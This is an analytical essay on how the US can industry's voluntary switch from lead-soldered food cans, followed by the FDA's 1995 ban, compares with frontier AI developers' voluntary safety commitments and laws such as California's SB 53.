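# The US phase-out of lead-soldered food cans as a precedent for voluntary AI safety commitments

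## Why firms sometimes act before a rule, and what a precedent can show

US can makers told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through their trade association that they had stopped producing food cans with lead solder, a lead-containing alloy melted into the seam, in November 1991 (Federal Register, 1993). In June 1995 the FDA banned lead-soldered food cans, including imports. The agency estimated that the ban would cost domestic firms little or nothing, and that converting canneries in exporting countries would have a one-time cost of at most $33 million to $70 million (Federal Register, 1995).

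The companies that build the most capable AI models have also made safety promises before any law required them to, and a few governments have begun to write parts of those promises into law. The cans look like a precedent because the industry moved first, the law followed, and most of the cost fell on competitors abroad. Whether they are one depends a good deal on why the can makers switched, since switching to save money leads to different results from switching to head off a law.

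In a voluntary phase-out, an industry gives up a material or practice before any law requires it to, as the can makers did with lead solder. AI developers have mostly made voluntary commitments, which are only public promises about a company's conduct, with no legal penalty for breaking them. A binding rule is a statute or regulation that a government can enforce with penalties, seizures or refusal of entry. Codification turns a practice that firms already follow, or say they follow, into a binding rule. A free rider is a firm that gains from others' restraint without sharing the burden.

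Some frontier AI developers (companies that train models among the most capable of the day) made commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2026. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to develop and publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they test for severe risks and what they will do if they find them (Maginative, *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53*). According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, and most risk management in the field remains voluntary.

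### Four reasons to move early

Firms sometimes switch before a rule requires it simply because the new method is cheaper or better. In that case, domestic firms will abandon the old practice with or without a rule. Any rule will come late, meet little domestic opposition, and mainly affect producers for whom switching is not yet profitable.

In Regulation's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), Thomas Lyon, an economist then at Indiana University, reviewed the usual explanations for voluntary environmental action and thought cost savings played a modest part. He describes how an environmental group helped Dow Chemical cut toxic emissions at a Michigan plant by 37 percent while saving $5.6 million a year. The group then invited 65 other firms to try the same thing, and none accepted. They may have distrusted the group, but if savings that large were easy to find, one would expect at least one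 of the firms to have tried.

Lyon prefers a political explanation, regulatory threat, in which the firm expects a rule if it does nothing. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that because organising for a new law takes citizens time and money, an industry can clean up just enough that organising no longer seems worth the trouble. As evidence, they show that companies released less toxic material as membership in conservation groups, their stand-in for the threat of regulation, went up. On this explanation, no rule follows where the strategy works, which is awkward for anyone hoping that promises lead to law.

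*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, published in *American Political Science Review*, supports this with experiments that described companies' voluntary programmes to voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator and a polluter bargaining under the threat of legislation. With a single firm, there is always some agreement that suits both sides, but how much pollution the firm agrees to cut depends on how likely the legislation is. This suggests that a firm may scale back a promise made under a serious threat once the threat goes away, at least if it can still go back on the promise.

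When a regulator threatens several firms together, one firm can free ride on another's cuts. Dawson and Segerson point out in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (2003) that most early models, including the one in Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), had only one firm and so could not include free riding. In Dawson and Segerson's example, two identical firms emit 10 units each, and the regulator threatens to tax both at $4 a unit unless they cut their total from 20 units to 16. Under the tax, each firm would cut to 8 units and earn a profit of $64. If one firm instead makes the whole cut itself, down to 6 units, it earns $84 and its competitor earns $100. The firm making the cut would much rather be its competitor, but it still earns more than it would under the tax, so it goes ahead and the two firms meet the target despite the free riding.

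The voluntary outcome is less secure when the target is higher. With a target of 12 units, a firm that volunteers alone earns $36, the same as it would earn under the tax, so both firms doing nothing is also a stable outcome. Voluntary schemes can therefore work despite free riders, but more easily when they require little.

Lyon also argues that industries tend to regulate themselves when they face a strong threat of regulation, whereas government-sponsored voluntary programmes in the United States tend to appear when there is no such threat, because stronger measures cannot pass. The Clinton administration proposed energy taxes in early 1993, had given up on them by June, and offered subsidies and voluntary programmes instead later that year. A company's pledge made at a government's invitation may therefore be a sign that no law is coming.

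Customers and courts supply a third kind of pressure. By 2018, about 90 percent of US food cans were free of linings made with bisphenol A (BPA), and the can industry's trade association attributed the change to consumer concern and market demand, the Food Packaging Forum reported. Liability works similarly, since a firm that expects to pay damages already counts the harm as a cost. Neither pressure needs a rule to complete the change, and both can reach a foreign supplier that sells to the same buyers. But somebody has to notice the harm and trace it to a product, which was difficult with lead. The FDA's 1993 notice in the Federal Register linked quite low levels of lead in children's blood to decreased intelligence and slower development, effects that no parent could have connected with a particular can without a laboratory.

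Finally, a firm may want the rule, because the rule will hurt its competitors more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pictured an industry with one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. Raise the fringe's costs and the fringe produces less, which lets the dominant firm charge more. The manoeuvre pays if the price rises by more than the dominant firm's own average cost at its original output. In their model, a cost increase of *c* for the fringe lifts the price by

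*c* × *s* / (*s* + *d*)

where *s* measures how strongly the fringe's output responds to price, *d* measures how strongly demand does, and the dominant firm's output stays put. Say a standard costs small canners 10 cents a can, and *s* equals *d*. The price goes up 5 cents, and a leader that can comply for less than 5 cents comes out ahead. A leader that has already converted complies for roughly nothing. Unlike a price war, this needs no spell of losses first, which makes it a more believable strategy.

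Lyon gives the example of DuPont and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. By the 1970s DuPont's patents had expired and margins were thin. In 1988, after new evidence of ozone damage, the company volunteered to stop making CFCs by 1999. Two years later the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000. DuPont gained most because it was well ahead on substitutes. According to Lyon, DuPont's commitment persuaded regulators because it showed that a company could stop voluntarily, so others could presumably be made to stop at a tolerable cost.

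Early action by firms can make a rule more or less likely, depending largely on who acts. Action by a whole industry tends to reduce demand for a law, whereas a single firm that moves before its competitors can make a law more likely by showing that compliance would be affordable.

The lead-solder phase-out does not fit the pre-emption account well. The entire domestic industry had moved away from lead solder by the end of 1991, which on that account should have made a ban unnecessary, but a ban followed. The most likely explanation is that the voluntary action did not cover imported cans, which US can makers could not fix by changing their own factories.

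### One conversion, or the same choice every year

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a can maker could convert its production lines now at a cost of 10, or wait. If a rule then requires conversion, the firm must convert in a hurry and pay 14. If no rule arrives, it pays nothing. If the chance of a rule is *p*, waiting costs 14*p* on average, so converting now costs less on average when *p* is above 10/14, or about 71%.

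That threshold is high, so a firm whose only motive is fear of a rule should usually wait, especially if it would rather pay later than sooner. Other motives lower the threshold. If waiting also costs the firm 3 in lost customers, whether or not a rule comes, it converts as soon as *p* passes 50%. If the new seam saves more than 10 over its working life, the firm converts even if it expects no rule. Early conversion alone is therefore poor evidence that the firm expected a law, since several smaller motives could together have led to the same decision.

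Some restraints have to be kept up, such as a round of safety testing that delays every product. Suppose such a restraint is worth 4 units a year to the firm in reputation and avoided trouble. It costs the firm 3 a year while rivals also hold back, and 5 once they stop, because they then reach the market first. The firm therefore gains 1 a year while its rivals hold back but would lose 1 a year after they stop, so it stops when they do.

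The can maker, however, can't recover the 10 once it has spent it, and it has no reason to spend more on putting the old machines back if a rival backslides. A new chief executive or government doesn't change that. (This assumes the new seam costs no more to run than the old one. If every new can cost extra, the conversion would also involve a recurring restraint.) With the restraint, firms must decide every year whether to continue. If there is a 10% chance each year that some rival abandons it, the chance that everyone keeps to it for ten years is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35%.

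This problem also differs from Dawson and Segerson's. In their example, a competitor's inaction gives the volunteer a reason to continue, because otherwise the tax will be imposed. Here, a competitor's inaction makes continuing more expensive. Voluntary restraint can survive a few holdouts in an industry that mainly fears a common rule, but it may not survive the first holdout in an industry where restraint means losing market share.

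Some AI safety work is done once, such as hardening a data centre against theft, but developers have to test each new model and decide again whether to delay its release. When Anthropic endorsed California's frontier AI bill, SB 53, it warned that without the bill laboratories "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. The warning supported Anthropic's case for the bill, but it was also something of an admission that Anthropic, as one of those laboratories, could face the same incentives.

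Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 only partly fits Salop and Scheffman's account of raising rivals' costs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company "actually already does" the testing disclosures in the bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. A California State Senate press release said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" to level the playing field. But the victims in Salop and Scheffman's account are small firms at the edge of the market, and SB 53 exempts startups and smaller companies. It binds Anthropic's large competitors, several of which, Anthropic noted, had already adopted similar approaches.

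In the invented example, a firm could want a rule without wishing its rivals any harm. If the rule holds everyone to the restraint, the restraint's cost stays at 3 and the firm stays 1 ahead each year. Without the rule, the firm would end up dropping the restraint and earning nothing from it. This motive is hard to tell apart from a wish to raise rivals' costs. But a firm with that wish would want the rule to weigh more heavily on others than on itself, while a firm afraid of being undercut needs only that the rule apply to every firm that matters.

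### What one remembered case can prove

People can look up the phase-out of lead-soldered cans because the rule that followed left notices, docket numbers and cost estimates. There would have been no ban, and much less to find, if the can makers' action had satisfied everybody. If regulatory threat works as Maxwell and colleagues describe, successful pre-emption leaves no rule behind, so a search for precedents among regulations will miss it. The can case therefore provides very little evidence of how often rules follow voluntary action. Estimating that would require a list of voluntary actions compiled without regard to what followed.

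Comparing more cases helps, within limits. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI, including voluntary company commitments, using a method political scientists call structured, focused comparison. He set the criteria for choosing cases before assessing any of them and put the same questions to each, but still concluded that six cases can reveal patterns, not establish causes. Lead solder has only three obvious comparisons: the later US phase-outs of BPA and of PFOA, a persistent industrial chemical, and Responsible Care, the chemical makers' conduct programme. Anyone who chooses these cases today already knows how they turned out.

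A single case can still refute a sweeping claim. If someone holds that industry always fights regulation, the eight comments the FDA received on its proposed ban are a problem, because three came from trade associations and all eight supported it. A case can also show which conditions were present together when events took a certain course, and one can then check whether AI has them. Six seem worth checking every time:

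- Did a working substitute exist when firms acted, or did they have to give something up?
- What did the change cost, and did firms pay once or go on paying?
- Could a firm go back cheaply, and would it gain by doing so?
- Could an outsider check compliance? A laboratory can measure the lead in a can of beans. A company's claim that it tested a model thoroughly is much harder to verify.
- Could the public see the harm and connect it with a product? This governs how much customers and courts can do, and how much political demand there is to pre-empt.
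- How much control did the government have over foreign supply? The FDA could refuse entry to a shipment of cans. An open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, need not pass through a port at all.

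## How US can makers gave up lead solder, 1979 to 1991

An ordinary food can of the 1970s was a cylinder of tinplate (thin steel coated with tin) with two round ends. Can makers had been able to crimp the ends on without solder since 1904, when the Sanitary Can Company patented a method. But the cylinder was rolled from a flat rectangle, and the side seam where two of the edges met still needed solder.

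### How lead got from the seam into the food

The FDA's 1993 Federal Register notice describes how the soldering worked. A machine crimped the two edges together and passed the can body over a pot of molten solder, where a rotating roll spread solder along the outside of the seam. A wiper then removed the excess. The seam was strong and leakproof only if a little solder bled through the folds to the inside, where some of it touched the food. Dust from around the solder pot and splashes at the wiper added more lead. Good housekeeping could reduce the dust and splashes, but it couldn't stop the solder from bleeding through, because the seal depended on it.

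In an FDA survey, food from lead-soldered cans contained an average of 210 parts of lead per billion, compared with 40 in food from other cans. Evaporated milk had once contained even more, averaging 520 parts per billion in 1972. It came in an older type of can with a small vent hole, which the canner also sealed with solder.

For decades the FDA did not object to lead solder in food cans. During the tin shortage of the Second World War, the War Production Board accepted solder that was up to 98% lead. In 1953 an assistant to the FDA commissioner told a chemical company that the agency had found no case of solder contributing "more than a trace contamination with lead". These assurances later mattered because US law does not treat a substance as a food additive if the FDA explicitly approved its use before September 1958. Can makers therefore never had to prove that solder was safe. To ban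 it, the FDA would have to show that it might injure health.

### What replaced solder, and what it cost

A welded seam contains no solder because the machine joins the edges by melting the can's own metal. Two copper wheels squeeze the overlapping edges together while a current of 1,500 to 2,000 amps passes through them at roughly 5 volts, according to Mundolatas, a can-industry technical site. The metal's resistance to the current heats it until it fuses. An alternating current makes two welds per cycle, so a machine running at 500 cycles a second makes 1,000 welds a second. If the seam moves at a metre per second, each weld is a millimetre long and the welds form a continuous line.

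Can makers had welding machines in the 1960s, but early versions were of little use for food cans. The first machines from Soudronic, a Swiss manufacturer, overlapped the can's edges by up to 4.5 millimetres and left a ridge too thick for varnish to cover. Tin from the plate also melted onto the electrodes and dirtied them. Soudronic kept the electrodes clean by running a copper wire between them and the can, and using each stretch of wire only once. In 1975 it introduced a flattened wire that cut the overlap to about a millimetre, which made welding practical for food cans. A 1978 version needed an overlap of no more than 0.3 millimetres and could weld over 500 cans a minute.

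The two-piece can has no side seam to solder, because a press draws its body and bottom from a single piece of metal.

A can maker could also have kept its soldering machines and switched to tin solder. Tin cost $5.20 a pound, compared with $0.58 for lead solder. A pound was enough for 500 cans, so the switch added a little under a cent to the cost of each can, or about $590,000 every year for a line making 64 million cans annually.

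A two-piece line cost $12 million to $15 million, and a can maker couldn't adjust it to make different sizes, so it suited soft drinks much better than food. A welding line cost $700,000 to $1.5 million, and 425 to 450 of them could match the output of 740 soldering lines. The FDA expected foreign firms that still had to convert to choose welding, because its long-run costs were lower.

It is harder to work out how much cheaper welding was. A firm needed about 0.6 of a welding line to replace one soldering line, or roughly $400,000 to $900,000 of equipment. The lead solder for that line cost only about $74,000 a year, so the saving on solder alone would have taken about 5 to 12 years to pay for the equipment. If welding was clearly cheaper, most of the saving must have come from something else. Fewer machines presumably meant fewer operators and less floor space. The FDA also thought welded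 cans could do without the tin coating that soldered cans needed, but Mundolatas recommends a moderate coat of tin for welding, so the saving may have come from using a thinner coat.

Quality was also an argument against solder. A soldered seam was much thicker than the rest of the can wall, which interfered with the seal where the lid crossed the seam, according to the trade magazine Food Quality & Safety.

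The FDA got its figures for welded and two-piece cans from a phone call to one can maker, Crown Cork & Seal, in March 1992. By then the domestic industry had finished converting, and the agency wanted to know what a ban would cost firms abroad. The figures are one company's estimate made in hindsight, so we can't infer from them what a can maker in 1979 expected to save. If 740 was the number of soldering lines in the US industry (it seems too specific for a made-up example), replacing them all with welding lines would have cost between $300 million and $675 million. That would have been much easier to pay over a decade than all at once, particularly if the new machines were cheaper to run.

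### Twelve years of conversion

Accounts differ on when the phase-out began. *Reducing Lead Exposure from Food* (Food Safety Magazine, 2009), by two FDA officials, puts the start in the late 1970s. Food Quality & Safety gives 1979, and the Los Angeles Times' *Lead in Cans* gives 1982. For the industry as a whole, 1982 is too late, because infant formula makers had stopped using lead-soldered cans by then.

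Efforts to reduce lead began with food for babies. During the 1970s the FDA worked with makers of evaporated milk, infant food and infant juice on voluntary quality programmes to reduce lead, according to its notice of the ban in the Federal Register (1995). In December 1974 it also proposed a legal limit of 300 parts per billion of lead in evaporated milk. Most commenters wanted a tougher rule, and some wanted a ban on soldered cans. The FDA never finalised the limit.

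By August 1979, the makers of infant juice had stopped using cans. That month the FDA published a notice with the broader goal of cutting the lead that people got from soldered cans by at least half within five years. It planned to do this with action levels, the concentrations above which it may act against a food. It also intended to replace the proposed milk limit with an action level, since canning technology was changing quickly and lead in milk was already falling. One commenter asked the agency not to go below the 1974 figure, warning of great economic hardship for the evaporated milk industry, but the industry switched to welded cans in 1986. An FDA survey in fiscal year 1985/86 found an average of 6 parts per billion in canned evaporated milk, about a hundredth of the 1972 level.

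In 1980 Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, and his colleague Dorothy Settle argued in the journal *Science* that regulators had badly underestimated the problem of lead in canned food. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *High lead levels in food cans may be a hazard*, they said regulators were comparing canned food with a "natural" lead level that was far too high. Lead was so widespread that it contaminated the laboratories measuring it, and when Patterson and Settle repeated some government measurements, they found errors as large as a factor of 1,000. By their measurements, canned tuna had 10,000 times as much lead as it would have had in prehistoric times. They wanted the industry to stop using soldered cans.

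In November 1982 petitioners asked the FDA for a more modest measure, a label warning people not to keep leftovers in soldered cans of acidic food such as tomatoes. The FDA's own researchers had shown in 1978 that lead moves into acidic food much faster once the can is open. More than ten years after the petition, the agency still had not acted on it. One reason it gave was that companies were already moving away from lead solder voluntarily.

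In June 1990, the National Food Processors Association, whose members included most of the large US food companies, called for an end to lead-soldered cans in testimony to a Senate committee. Its recommendation covered both the food its members imported and the food they packed in the US. By December, only about 5% of US-made food cans, or over a billion, still had lead solder, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Consumers Can Help Get the Lead Out*. US can makers had stopped producing lead-soldered food cans by 28 November 1991. Canneries still had empty ones in stock, and the can makers' association expected them to fill the last of these in the summer of 1992.

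The figures for the decline depend on which cans one counts. CDC's *Blood Lead Levels* used industry data on food and soft-drink cans together, of which 47% had lead solder in 1980 and 0.9% in 1990. For food cans alone, the Los Angeles Times reported a fall from more than 90% to about 5% over roughly the same decade. The combined figure starts much lower, most likely because many soft drinks already came in two-piece cans.

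The two figures for 1990 don't fit together well. If no soft-drink can had lead solder by then, both could be right only if food cans made up 18% of the total, while the 1980 figures imply a share of up to about half. Soft drinks may have grown enough to explain the difference, or the newspaper's 5% may have been a year or so out of date. Either way, the conversion was nearly complete before the food processors recommended it.

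### Lead in food and lead in blood

The clearest improvement was in food for babies. *Identification and reduction of sources of dietary lead in the United States* (Bolger, Yess and colleagues, 1996) reports that makers cut the lead in infant foods by about 80 to 90%, mainly by no longer using cans and by handling the food more carefully. This reduction therefore can't all be credited to welded seams. *Lead in canned foods*, a 1981 article, already attributes significant reductions in lead in evaporated milk, infant formula, baby food and canned food for adults to the FDA's work with industry. Most food cans still had soldered seams at about that time, which suggests that cleaner soldering and handling had achieved a fair amount.

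Lead in the overall diet also fell sharply. The FDA's Total Diet Study, which tests foods Americans typically eat, showed a two-year-old's daily lead intake falling from 44 micrograms (millionths of a gram) in 1980 to 5 in 1988. For infants aged 6 to 11 months, it fell from 34 to 5.

The FDA called the decline of soldered cans "undoubtedly" one of the main reasons for the fall in dietary lead. But by its own account, cans had contributed only 14 to 45% of the lead in the diet. Even at 45%, removing all the solder would have cut the two-year-old's intake only from 44 micrograms to about 24. The phase-out of leaded petrol, which began in the United States in 1973, probably explains much of the rest. The officials in Food Safety Magazine explain that exhaust fumes put lead onto crops and grazing land.

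Petrol complicates the evidence from blood even more. Average blood lead in the US population fell by 78% between a national survey in 1976–1980 and another in 1988–1991, the CDC found. The share of children aged 1 to 5 with at least 10 micrograms per decilitre, a level that can affect their mental development, fell from 88.2% to 8.9%. But the lead used in petrol also fell by 99.8% between 1976 and 1990. Because leaded petrol and lead-soldered cans nearly disappeared across the whole country at the same time, it is hard to separate their effects using a national average. The CDC thought that these two changes had probably contributed most to the decline, but did not try to estimate the share due to each. Controls on lead in paint, plumbing and workplaces helped some people too.

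As a rough guess, cans were responsible for between a fifteenth and a fifth of the improvement. The FDA assumed that each microgram of lead a child takes in per day raises blood lead by 0.16 micrograms per decilitre. If cans supplied 14 to 45% of the two-year-old's 44 micrograms, they added about 1 to 3 micrograms per decilitre. Children aged 1 to 2 averaged 4.1 in the later survey. If their levels had also fallen by 78%, they started at nearly 19 and fell by about 15.

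This is crude, and the FDA's numbers aren't entirely consistent. The agency also estimated that a two-year-old whose canned food all came from soldered cans would get 50 micrograms of lead a day from that food, more than it measured in the whole diet in 1980. But the solder would have supplied about 40 of those micrograms, and even that would explain less than half of the drop in blood lead.

### How voluntary was it?

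The phase-out was legally voluntary, but it probably wasn't much of a sacrifice. Most likely, the industry converted mainly because welding was a better way to make cans, while pressure from the FDA and concern about babies determined which foods' cans changed first.

The timing supports the cost explanation. Welding became practical for food cans between 1975 and 1978, and the conversion began almost immediately afterwards. Cost also helps explain why the industry went so much further than the FDA had asked. Segerson and Miceli's account of bargaining under threat implies that an industry worried only about the FDA would aim for something like the 50% cut. But a can maker that installs a welding line removes all the solder from that line's cans. If it then converts its other lines because welding is cheaper to run, it passes 50% without aiming to. The conversion took twelve years, which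 suggests that firms replaced old machines gradually. This is an inference, because the FDA's notices don't record why individual companies converted when they did.

Cost explains the order much less well. Infant juice was out of cans by 1979, infant formula was out of soldered cans by 1982, and evaporated milk followed in 1986, while some other foods took until 1991. The products that changed early were the ones the FDA had been working on and the ones most likely to alarm parents. Firms that cared only about cost would probably have converted their busiest lines first, whatever the cans held. Cost explains the change in infant juice especially poorly, because its makers didn't wait for a cheaper can.

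The threat of regulation therefore played some part, and the industry's action delayed regulation in the US for a long time, although a ban eventually followed. The FDA withdrew its proposed limit for evaporated milk in 1993 because the milk industry had stopped using soldered cans, and it had left the labelling petition alone partly for a similar reason. This is roughly what Maxwell and colleagues would predict.

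The threat was fairly weak, though. The milk limit had been only a proposal for nearly nineteen years, and because of the old approvals, the FDA had to show that solder might be harmful. The agency may also have held back because firms were converting for their own reasons. In 1979 it was already citing rapid technical progress as a reason to put off a fixed limit on milk.

Shoppers couldn't see the lead in their food, but they could identify soldered cans by the seam. At Patterson's suggestion, the Christian Science Monitor's reporter looked through the kitchen cupboard and found soldered seams on can after can. A worried shopper could have done the same and bought something else. It is unclear whether many did, and the FDA's account of the phase-out doesn't mention lost sales or lawsuits. The can makers' direct customers were food companies, whose association recommended a phase-out, but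 by 1990 only stragglers were left to persuade.

California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, may also have sped up the end of the phase-out. It requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to listed chemicals. In the Los Angeles Times' *Rectifying a Toxic Mistake*, from August 1989, David Roe, who helped write the measure, listed the disappearance of lead solder from food cans in California among its achievements. If he was right, the last stage of the phase-out was less voluntary than it looks. But Roe had an interest in the law's success, and food that met federal standards was exempt from the warnings at the time. Infant formula and evaporated milk had also moved out of lead-soldered cans before the law could have had much effect.

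There is little sign that can makers converted to raise their rivals' costs. A ban would have hurt any company that still ran soldering lines, and the food processors' 1990 recommendation applied to their own imports. The incentives changed once the last domestic soldering line stopped, because almost all the new lead-soldered cans that a ban could then block were foreign.

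## Imported cans and the federal ban of 1995

After the domestic phase-out, the FDA estimated that lead-soldered cans might still hold up to 230 million pounds of imported food a year, or as much as 10% of food imports, according to *Lead Threat Lessens, But Mugs Pose Problem* (1993) in the agency's magazine, *FDA Consumer*. The percentage looks wrong because it implies imports of only about 9 pounds of food per person each year. The FDA probably meant 10% of imported canned food.

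Even so, imports were a small remnant of the original problem. If a typical can held a pound, there were less than a quarter as many imported cans as the billion-plus soldered cans that US firms still made in 1990, near the end of their own phase-out. But imported canned food was a staple for some families, particularly recent immigrants from Latin America and Asia, and their children could get a lot of lead from it.

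### The San Diego case

In 1991 a screening programme in San Diego County found a dangerously high level of lead in the blood of an 18-month-old child. The parents had regularly given the child Jumex, a brand of canned fruit nectar, which they bought at a grocery across the Mexican border. The FDA tested the brand and found 255 to 1,084 parts per billion of lead, the highest levels in three years of testing, the Los Angeles Times reported.

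At the time, the FDA considered 6 micrograms of lead a day, from all sources, the most a young child could tolerate. About a teaspoon of the most contaminated nectar contained that much, as did a tablespoon and a half of the least contaminated. A child who drank 200 grams a day would have taken in between 51 and 217 micrograms. By the FDA's rule of thumb for converting intake to blood lead, that would add roughly 8 to 35 micrograms per decilitre. A level of 10 is enough to affect a child's mental development.

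The parents had carried the cans over the border themselves, which no import rule would have prevented. But investigators found that the same nectar had entered the United States commercially, and a nationwide recall followed. The FDA also found potentially hazardous levels of lead in imported refried beans, jalapeño peppers and mandarin oranges. FDA Consumer predicted that a ban on soldered cans would prevent cases like the one in San Diego. The ban could protect families who shopped in Mexico only if Mexican canners changed the cans they sold in Mexico.

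### Canners abroad were already switching

Starting in mid-1990, the FDA wrote to more than 65 countries that might export food in soldered cans, telling them that US food companies were voluntarily giving up lead solder and that it was concerned about imports. In its 1995 Federal Register notice, the FDA named five countries that had told it their canners were also switching or planned to, which suggests that some foreign firms did not wait for a law to make them change. Denmark's meat canners gave their own date for switching when they commented on the proposed ban.

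| Country | Who told the FDA, and when | Expected end of lead solder |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Health ministry, August 1990 | Early 1991 |
| Hungary | National food-hygiene institute, September 1990 | End of 1993 at the latest |
| Poland | National hygiene institute, December 1990 | 1992 |
| Guatemala | Alimentos Kern, a food company, April 1991 | 1992 |
| Mexico | Government, July 1992 | October 1992 |
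| Denmark | Meat canners' trade association, after the June 1993 proposal | End of 1995 |

These were mostly forecasts, and some were probably optimistic. The FDA cited a later report only for Mexico, whose government said in June 1993, eight months after the date it had given, that 90% of the country's can manufacturers did not use lead solder. The other 10% could have been making many more than a tenth of the cans. The information from Guatemala came from a single company. By 1995 most of the replies were more than four years old, and the FDA did not report whether Brazil, Hungary, Poland or Guatemala had met their dates.

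Still, the FDA's letters can't have started all of this. Brazil answered within weeks or months of the first letters and expected its canners to finish by early the next year. A national canning industry could hardly plan and complete a conversion that quickly, so Brazilian firms must have begun earlier, perhaps because the improved welding machines appealed to them for the same reasons they appealed to US can makers. American customers may also have added pressure, since the food processors' 1990 recommendation against lead solder covered the food they imported.

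The ban therefore affected a group of foreign canners that was probably already shrinking. The rate of decline is hard to estimate because nobody seems to have counted imported soldered cans each year.

### From emergency limits to a ban

The FDA first set emergency action levels for lead in food from lead-soldered cans on 1 April 1993. The levels were 80 parts per billion for fruit drinks, which small children drink a lot of, and 250 for all other food. The FDA could not use them to order manufacturers to stop using lead solder, but it could act against any food above the limit, including by recall. It had announced more than thirteen years earlier, in 1979, that it would set such levels.

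Trade rules required the United States to notify other countries. GATT (1993), the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, circulated the notice on 4 June, three days after the deadline for comments.

The nectar from San Diego would have exceeded the limits, but they were too loose to solve the problem. A child drinking juice with 80 parts per billion of lead would reach the FDA's daily maximum after 75 grams, or about a third of a cup. Food from soldered cans in the FDA's earlier survey averaged 210 parts per billion, which was below the general limit of 250. The FDA described the limits as an interim measure while it worked on a ban.

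On 21 June 1993, the FDA proposed banning lead-soldered cans for both domestic and imported food, and GATT circulated the notice with seven weeks left for comments (GATT, 1993). The FDA argued that young children's daily lead intake was already near or above the tolerable maximum, that solder added to it, and that canners could do without solder.

The FDA had to justify a ban because lead solder had prior sanctions, the term in food law for approvals given before 1958. The agency's regulations directed it to write known prior sanctions into its rules, which would have meant formally listing lead solder as permitted. Instead, the FDA acknowledged the old approvals and used its power to prohibit a sanctioned use that might injure health, which didn't require proof that solder had injured anyone in particular.

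One of the eight commenters supported the ban but objected to the word "revoke". The commenter argued that a prior sanction is a fact about what officials approved before 1958, and that the FDA can forbid a use but cannot undo the approval. The agency called this a semantic point that made no difference to its action. The distinction may have mattered slightly more than the agency suggested, because inspectors later refused soldered cans on the ground that solder was an unsafe food additive, and a substance with a prior sanction is not legally an additive.

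All eight comments supported the ban. Three came from trade associations representing can makers, the food industry and Danish meat canners, and the other five came from a labour union, a state government, two non-profit groups and one individual. The disagreements were about details. One commenter pointed out that the draft described solder in the ends of cans, although canners by then soldered only the side seams. The FDA changed the text to cover solder anywhere in a metal food can.

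The FDA published the final rule on 27 June 1995, two years after proposing it. From 27 December 1995, no new stock of food in lead-soldered cans could enter the US market. Shops and warehouses could sell existing stock until 27 June 1996, as long as the food did not contain enough lead to be harmful, with the 1993 limits as a guide. After that the FDA dropped the limits. It also closed the 1982 petition for warning labels because there would be no lead-soldered cans left to label.

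Both delays must have helped importers more than US canneries, which had expected to fill their last soldered cans in the summer of 1992.

### The Danish request

The Danish meat canners supported the ban but wanted 24 months to comply instead of six. They expected to finish converting their lines by the end of 1995, at a cost of about 30 million kroner, which the FDA converted to $4.4 million. They also said that the meat in their large cans was packed in a plastic bag, which would keep out most of the lead.

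The FDA refused, saying that its main concern was children's health and that it had been warning exporters since 1990. It also noted that six months from publication would be the end of 1995 anyway, when the Danes expected to be ready.

The canners therefore got the time they wanted even though they lost the argument, largely because the FDA took so long to finish the rule. If the FDA had published it at the end of 1993, a six-month deadline would have shut the remaining Danish soldering lines out of the US market for about a year and a half.

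The agency did not answer the point about plastic bags. It might have had a good answer, since an exception for bagged meat would have required inspectors to open cans to see which ones qualified. But without the exception, the ban covered some cans that were probably adding little lead to the food.

### Who paid

The Danish estimate alone would be 6% to 13% of the FDA's upper bound of $33 million to $70 million for converting foreign canneries. The FDA weighed this cost, and almost no cost in the United States, against $80 million in benefits from lower blood lead over 20 years, discounted at 6% a year.

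Spread evenly over the 20 years at the same rate, the benefits come to about $7 million a year and the costs to between $3 million and $6 million. At the high cost estimate, the benefits exceed the costs by only about $1 million a year, a thin margin for a rule with no organised opponents. The margin would have looked thinner if US firms had needed to convert at the same time, although their conversion would have brought much larger benefits.

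Foreign firms may have passed some of the cost on to American customers. If they passed on all of it, 230 million pounds of food a year would have cost about 1 to 3 cents more per pound. They probably couldn't pass on that much, because shoppers could often buy the same kind of food in a domestic can or from a foreign canner that had already converted.

A more serious difficulty is that canners would have incurred some of the cost without a ban. If Danish, Polish or Mexican canners were converting anyway, the ban caused neither their spending nor the resulting improvement in children's health. The ban's costs and benefits would then both be smaller than the FDA's figures, and most of each would come from canners who had no plans to change.

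American firms also seem unlikely to have wanted the ban in order to hurt competitors, in the way Salop and Scheffman describe. US can makers were well placed for the ban by then, but an extra one to three cents a pound on a small part of the market would not have raised prices much. One trade association told the FDA that the deadlines were fair to both domestic and foreign food manufacturers, provided the first one applied only to food newly entering the market. It had little reason to volunteer this if the aim was to damage foreign canners. The Danish canners, who did have to pay the extra cost, also supported the ban.

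A likelier explanation is that US firms had nothing to lose from the ban. They may also have worried that another case like San Diego would put people off canned food in general, although none of them seems to have made that argument to the FDA. Either motive would explain why they didn't resist the ban, without suggesting that they would have supported it in 1980, when most of their own cans had lead in the seam.

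### Testing the seam instead of the food

Before the ban took effect, FDA staff who suspected a shipment had to analyse the food and show that its lead exceeded the action level. The FDA's *Import Alert #99-12* (1997), which gave inspectors guidance on which products they could hold at the border, made the procedure much simpler. Inspectors could test the solder itself, and a single positive can was enough to detain a whole shipment. If only some of the cans had lead solder, the importer could propose sorting them and bringing in those without it.

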